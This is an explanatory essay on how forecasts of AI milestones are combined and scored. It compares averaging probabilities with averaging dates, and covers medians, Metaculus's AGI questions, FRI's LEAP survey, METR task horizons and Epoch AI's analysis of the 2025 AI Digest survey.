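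Adamczewski informally estimated that more than 15% of the gamma fits were extremely poor. He tried a rule similar to the log score, and then a set of flexible curves that pass exactly through all three points, but neither changed the combined forecast much. He had developed the flexible curves for a commercial tool, so he had no obvious motive to play down their effect. His tentative explanation for the small change is that most of the gamma fits were acceptable. The combined curve therefore seems safe to use, but the original answers are a better source for an individual researcher's 10% or 90% date.

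### Averaging probabilities or averaging dates

Analysts can combine several curves in two directions. They can average the probabilities at each date:

F(t) = (F₁(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

Or they can average the dates at each probability:

Q(p) = (Q₁(p) + … + Qₙ(p)) / n

Qᵢ(p) is the date by which forecaster i thinks the event has probability p of happening. On a graph with dates along the bottom, averaging probabilities means averaging the forecasters' curves vertically, and averaging dates means averaging them horizontally.

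Two invented forecasters, Ella and Femi, disagree completely. Ella spreads her probability evenly from the start of 2028 to the start of 2032, and Femi spreads his evenly from 2038 to 2042.

| Probability that the milestone arrives before | Ella | Femi | Averaging probabilities | Averaging dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| 2033 | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| 2035 | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
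| 2037 | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| 2040 | 100% | 50% | 75% | 100% |

Averaging the probabilities produces two separate humps, each with half the probability. Averaging the dates puts the 0% point halfway between 2028 and 2038 and the 100% point halfway between 2032 and 2042. This gives a flat distribution from 2033 to 2037, where neither forecaster placed any probability. If the milestone arrived in 2030, that combined forecast would get a log score of minus infinity, even though Ella's forecast included that year.

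Averaging dates looks absurd here because Ella and Femi seem to believe different theories, and only one of them can be right. It makes more sense when people are estimating the same thing with some error. If two analysts extrapolate the same trend from slightly different data, one's date may be too early and the other's too late, and the average may be more accurate than either.

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, proved that both methods give the same mean, which is 2035 for Ella and Femi. Averaging quantiles (dates, in this case) always gives a narrower distribution. In their comparison using forecasts of economic growth and inflation from the American Survey of Professional Forecasters, averaging quantiles did better whether the averaged probabilities were overconfident or underconfident.

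Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, got nearly the opposite result from 49 studies of expert judgment. He tested whether outcomes fell within the combined distributions about as often as they should. Distributions made by averaging quantiles failed the test at the 5% level in 28 studies, while those made by averaging probabilities with equal weights failed in only 2, about as many as chance alone would produce. Yu, Taylor and Meng, in *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining*, found that for forecasts of COVID-19 deaths, either method could be better, depending on the part of the distribution.

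The width of the individual forecasts probably explains much of this. Averaging quantiles gives a narrower result, which helps if people's curves are too wide and hurts if they are already too narrow. For AI dates, averaging probabilities seems safer because nobody has yet been able to practice forecasting human-level AI and check the results. Economic forecasters see new figures every quarter and can learn how wrong they tend to be.

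Averaging dates also gives misleading results when a few answers are enormous. In the 2023 survey, the median answer for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 20 years, but the mean was 1,310 years. For full automation of labour, the mean was about 784,000 years. A forecaster who gives "never" a 25% chance has no date to average for any probability above 75%.

Averaging probabilities has the opposite weakness, since it barely responds to the difference between a small probability and a tiny one. Adamczewski compares forecasts of 1% and 10%, which average 5.5%, with forecasts of 0.1% and 10%, which average 5.05%. An alternative is to convert each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), and take their geometric mean (for two forecasts, the square root of the product). Converted back to probabilities, the results are 3.2% and 1.0%. Using this method makes sense only if the person who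 said 0.1% had good reason to be so confident. The method also fails when some people answer 0% or 100%, as many survey respondents did, because a single 0% can pull the result to zero.

### Why medians agree in both directions

The median gives the same result whether it is taken over probabilities at a fixed date or over dates at a fixed probability. Suppose an odd number of forecasters each give a rising curve. If more than half of them give a probability of at least 50% by 2035, the median probability for 2035 is at least 50%. Those same people have 50% dates of 2035 or earlier, so the median 50% date is also 2035 or earlier. The same argument works for any date and any probability.

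With an even number of forecasters, the median is usually the midpoint between the two middle values, and the two directions can again give different results. Ella and Femi are only two people, so their median is the same as their average. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* (2013) gives the equivalence between the two directions only under certain conditions. It also shows that the median is better calibrated than the average of probabilities when experts are independent and well calibrated. Experts on AI read the same papers and talk to each other, so their independence is doubtful.

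The median can also hide a minority's view. If Gita joins the group with a flat forecast from 2030 to 2034, the median curve is the same as hers. It gives a 100% chance of arrival before 2034, although Femi, one of the group's three members, considers arrival by then impossible.

Adamczewski used medians when he reanalysed the 2023 survey. He also pooled the questions about tasks and occupations, giving each equal weight, and replaced the gamma curves with his flexible ones.

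| Method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks only, average of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations only, average of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Tasks and occupations, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The 2110 figure for occupations comes from Adamczewski's recalculation and differs slightly from the published 2116. The median's effect is clearest in the last column. Pooling the two questions and averaging the probabilities would have put the 80% date between 2110 and 2843. The median brings it forward to 2103 because it gives no extra weight to respondents who expect to wait for centuries. It makes the early dates later because it also discounts the minority who expect full automation soon.

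Adamczewski thinks switching to medians has a large effect, but his confidence that it's an improvement is "very low". He is much more confident that analysts should show how much respondents disagree. His combined curve reaches 20% by 2048, but the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for that date.

### What Metaculus does

Metaculus calculates the Community Prediction on yes/no questions as a median of people's forecasts. On numeric and date questions, it averages probabilities instead, by taking a weighted average of everyone's cumulative distributions. The headline value or date is the median of that combined distribution, so "median" refers to a different calculation than it does on yes/no questions.

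Metaculus uses the same weights for yes/no questions and probability distributions. It keeps each person's latest forecast, numbers the forecasts from oldest to newest, and gives forecast n a weight proportional to e^√n. With 100 forecasters, the newest 12 forecasts get about half the total weight. Metaculus retired its other method, the Metaculus Prediction, in November 2024.

A median can be a poor headline figure for a quantity with a long upper tail, because a small chance of a huge value raises the mean but hardly affects the median. *Metaculus and medians* discusses a 2022 question about monkeypox infections, for which the combined forecast had a median of about 248,000. The post argues that the median was four to seven times too low as a headline figure for readers who wanted to know how large the outbreak was likely to be.

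The two methods can also make the formats disagree even when each forecaster is consistent. Suppose Ella, Femi and Gita forecast on Metaculus and have equal weight. When asked whether the milestone will arrive before 2035, Ella and Gita enter the maximum of 99.9% and Femi enters the minimum of 0.1%, so the Community Prediction is 99.9%. If they answer "When will it arrive?" instead, Metaculus averages their curves, and the combined forecast gives about a 67% chance of arrival before 2035.

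## How do FRI, Epoch AI and Metaculus ask about AI milestones, and which answers can be checked?

A yes/no question with a deadline can be checked once the deadline arrives, but a "when" question can be checked only after the event happens or the question's date range ends. The first results for "when" questions therefore all come from milestones that arrived early.

Suppose that at the start of 2027 a forecaster predicts when 100 AI milestones will arrive, spreading the probability for each evenly over the next 20 years, and that these probabilities are exactly right. About 25 of the milestones will arrive before 2032. Because the forecaster's median for each was 2037, anyone who grades only those 25 will see that all of them came at least five years early and conclude that the forecaster badly underestimated the pace of AI progress. Grading yes/no questions before their deadlines causes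 the same problem.

The remedy is to also count the milestones that haven't arrived. A date distribution includes a probability that the milestone would have arrived by today, and we can already check whether it did. The invented forecaster gave each of the 100 milestones a 25% chance of arriving before 2032, and 25 did.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that almost everyone had expected AI to advance more slowly, superforecasters most of all. Counting only the milestones that arrived early can make forecasts look too slow, but that doesn't explain Todd's own error. He had forecast how capable AI would be at a fixed date, the end of 2026, and his numbers were too low.

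People can also disagree about when AI reached a milestone. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which graded an earlier survey's forecasts for 32 milestones, calls it "hard and subjective" to work out when AI first achieved something. On a yes/no question, disagreement about the date matters only if the event falls close to the deadline.

### When the question breaks

Questions in either format can go unscored if their criteria don't fit what happens. Metaculus resolves a question as ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened, perhaps because reports conflict or a data source has disappeared. It annuls a question when the facts are clear but the question doesn't cover them, or when one of its assumptions was false. Forecasters receive no score in either case. Before April 2023, Metaculus called both outcomes ambiguous. One question it called ambiguous asked whether, before 2026, Facebook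 would introduce a feature explaining its news feed recommendations, but Facebook had already done so before the question opened.

The possibility of annulment can distort forecasts. A leak might prove that a government has secretly trained a certain kind of model, but it's hard to imagine what would prove that it hasn't. If forecasters expect such a question to end in either Yes or annulment, their best answer is 99.9% whatever they believe, because their forecasts will be scored only if the question resolves Yes. Metaculus tries to avoid such questions. For the questions it considers most important, it can appoint a Resolution Council, a person or group with authority to decide the outcome.

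### Metaculus's AGI question

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, so a question about it needs detailed criteria. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) stays open until December 2199. To qualify, a single unified system must, among other things, reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test. Judges exchange text, images and audio with the system and with people, ask difficult questions, and try to tell the system from the people.

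These criteria make the question possible to resolve, but they also narrow it. A system that can do most office work might still fail because the judges recognise its style, or go untested because a company sees no reason to organise the test. Metaculus also has a question about "weakly general" AI. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* lists some of its requirements, including exploring all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. A system that proves new theorems wouldn't count until someone showed that it could also do this.

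In the second half of 2026, about 1,900 forecasters on Metaculus had a combined median of November 8, 2030 for the first general AI system, with quartiles of March 2028 and October 2036. The median had been April 2030 in February 2025, and Longterm Wiki recorded April 2033 a year later. For weakly general AI, the median was September 2027. An earlier median of January 2026 has now passed, but a median leaves a 50% chance of a later date.

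Part of the older AGI forecast can already be scored. In February 2025, Metaculus showed a 25% chance of AGI arriving by October 10, 2026. Unless Metaculus decides that some system had met the criteria by then, the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.06 for that deadline. That score provides little information about how well the forecast distributed the other 75% of the probability.

### LEAP and its two kinds of question

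FRI regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public in a project called LEAP. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three rounds, or waves, of the project, which had recruited 339 experts. For yes/no questions, panelists give a probability, often for several deadlines. For many quantities, they give their 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles for the value on fixed dates.

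LEAP scores each quantile separately. At the 25% quantile, the penalty is 0.75 points for each unit of overestimation and 0.25 points for each unit of underestimation, so forecasters do best by choosing a value they think the outcome has a 75% chance of exceeding. At the median, the penalty is 0.5 points per unit in either direction. For the share of American work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, the median expert gave a 25% quantile of 9% and a median of 18%. If the answer turns out to be 15%, each of those forecasts will receive a penalty of 1.5 points.

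The quantiles also show how unsure each expert is. Murphy and colleagues fitted a curve to each expert's answers. They attributed 49% of the total variation to individuals' own uncertainty, which a chart of the experts' medians would leave out, and 51% to disagreement between experts.

Where possible, FRI resolves its questions using outside data, such as government employment statistics, and it names experts to decide the answer when the data are missing. But it left a question about AI in classrooms out of its analysis because participants had interpreted it in opposite ways. It also doesn't plan to resolve a question it calls "inherently subjective", which compares AI's impact with that of electricity or agriculture.

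### A share of the panel is not a probability

In the first wave, FRI also described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. It asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would then choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. FRI first reported these figures as the experts' probabilities for the scenarios.

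titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed how far the two can differ. To adapt one of the post's examples, suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The panelist expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The average expected share is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or 36%. That is the best answer if FRI scores by squared error, as LEAP does for single numbers. If FRI scored by absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, because that outcome is much more likely than 90%. The same belief can therefore appear as 23%, 36% or 20%.

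FRI corrected the wording in the report and in its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, which now say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the question itself, saying that people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true and that a panel vote gives it something to score. FRI also said that the error did not greatly affect the report's main findings, which titotal largely accepted.

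It is useful for FRI to have a question it can score, but the correction doesn't fully fix this one. A superforecaster on the panel said he had misread the question, and others probably did too, so nobody knows how many of the answers were probabilities. titotal suggests asking for the probability of each scenario directly and adding a second question about the panel's vote. A commenter on the post raised a separate problem. Even the slow scenario includes household robots that can load a dishwasher, so panelists who expected less progress had no lower option.

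### An AGI forecast in two parts

LEAP's eighth wave, from April 20 to May 11, 2026, avoided this confusion by asking panelists for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Panelists then gave the year in which they would expect this, assuming that it happens. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of useful non-physical tasks, in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

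The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100. Assuming agreement does happen by then, the median dates by which it had a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of happening were 2039, 2050 and 2065. The overall chance of agreement by each date is lower, because these percentages leave out the 20% chance of no agreement before 2100.

| Panel agrees that AGI exists by | If it agrees before 2100 | Overall |
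|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

On these figures, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%, and it reaches 50% in the late 2050s. But the Forecasting Research Institute summarised the result as a median forecast that AGI "will occur by 2050".

Multiplying group medians only approximates the median of the experts' overall probabilities. Suppose three experts give 80%, 95% and 40% for agreement before 2100, and 20%, 50% and 80% for agreement by 2050 if it happens at all. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the experts' own overall probabilities are 16%, 47.5% and 32%, with a median of 32%. The approximation is better if the people who are most confident about AGI also expect it soonest, which seems likely. FRI could avoid the approximation by multiplying each person's answers before taking the median.

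The question will also need a panel for as long as it stays open, but FRI introduced LEAP as a three-year survey. Someone will have to extend it or assemble a similar panel to check the experts' forecasts for 2050.

### Fixing the level or fixing the date

METR measures AI progress by how long a human expert would need to do the software tasks that a model can complete. In the eighth wave of LEAP, FRI asked when a model would reach an 80% success rate on tasks of eight hours or more. It also asked what length of task the best model would be able to complete at that success rate by the end of 2026.

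| Median forecast | Year a model reaches eight hours | Longest tasks by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2030 | 3.4 hours |
| Superforecasters | 2028 | 3.5 hours |
| Public | 2037 | 3 hours |

The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The record can't fall unless METR revises its measurements, so the public's median forecast was already too low with more than seven months to go. The experts' median was only 18 minutes above the new record. Companies have released stronger models since then, so the final record will probably be higher.

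At the end of the year, we can measure every forecaster's error on the fixed-date question in hours. We can't measure their errors on the fixed-level question, which will be in years, until a model reaches eight hours, and that could take a long time if progress stalls.

The two sets of answers are hard to reconcile. Going from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours in December means doubling about every seven months. At that pace, AI would reach eight hours around September 2027, but the median expert said 2030. Experts may expect progress to slow. They may also answer differently when asked for a date than when asked for a level, just as respondents to the AI Impacts survey answered differently when asked for dates than when asked for probabilities.

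### Has AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem?

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of seven famous mathematical problems, only one of which had been solved by the summer of 2025. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked whether AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, one of the other six by each of three deadlines.

| Deadline | Median expert | Middle half of experts | Median's Brier score if Yes |
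|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 10% | 3–20% | 0.81 |
| End of 2030 | 20% | 10–50% | 0.64 |
| End of 2040 | 60% | 30–81% | 0.16 |

Six of the problems were still unsolved when LEAP asked, including the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

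Under the terms in Murphy and colleagues, a Yes to LEAP's question requires, besides the proof itself, credible reports by the Clay Institute that AI has found a solution, or that people have found one and testify to substantial help from AI. If people found it with AI's help, most of a panel of five specialists must also agree that AI's part was original, important and unlikely to have been produced without AI. Without a credible report, the answer is No.

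The timing of a report could therefore affect the score more than the timing of the proof. The Clay Institute waits at least two years after a solution's publication before awarding a prize, so a prize can't come before late 2028. LEAP's terms require only a report of a solution. The median expert's 10% gets a Brier score of 0.81 if the institute reports a solution by the end of 2027 and the other conditions are met, but 0.01 if the institute says nothing until it awards the prize. In both cases, the proof appeared more than a year before the deadline.

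Some panelists with low forecasts had pointed to the two-year rule. Others doubted that the AI methods of the time could produce the deep new ideas such a proof needs. If the 2027 question resolves No, both groups will score well, but only the first will have been right about the reason. LEAP also collects written reasons, so readers can tell the two groups apart.

### Epoch AI and the 2025 AI Digest survey

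At the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI progress over the coming year, and 421 took part. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Seven questions asked for a number and, optionally, a range that the respondent thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Only 111 to 149 people per question gave a valid range.

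| Result for 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | Ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath, difficult mathematics | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
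| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The numbers show how large each miss was. Forecasters expected much less revenue than the companies earned, and a yes/no question could easily have hidden this. If the survey had asked whether revenue would pass $15 billion, most forecasters in a group with a median forecast of $16 billion would have correctly answered yes.

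On average, 77% of the ranges contained the outcome, close to the intended 80%. That is encouraging, but everyone forecast the same seven outcomes, and people who volunteer a range may be more careful than those who don't. A range also doesn't show which values inside it are most likely.

Forecasters answered four yes/no questions about whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings. The question about persuasion lapsed when OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April 2025. For the other three, the median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI's models reached the higher level in all three areas. The average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, although three questions are too few to judge the forecasters by. The results don't show whether the models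 barely reached the higher levels or went far past them.

Numeric questions can also be hard to score. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so scores from before and after aren't fully comparable. Epoch AI raised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis, and the 86% in the table may refer to the older figure. For FrontierMath, forecasters saw a starting score of about 25% from OpenAI's own tests, but the outcome was based on Epoch AI's tests, which had given the same model about 19%.

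The survey also asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and half of the respondents said by 2030. Their forecasts on the five benchmarks were about as accurate as those of respondents who gave later dates, and the small difference could easily have been due to chance. Epoch AI points out that people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about how much they can infer from those scores about when human-level AI will arrive.
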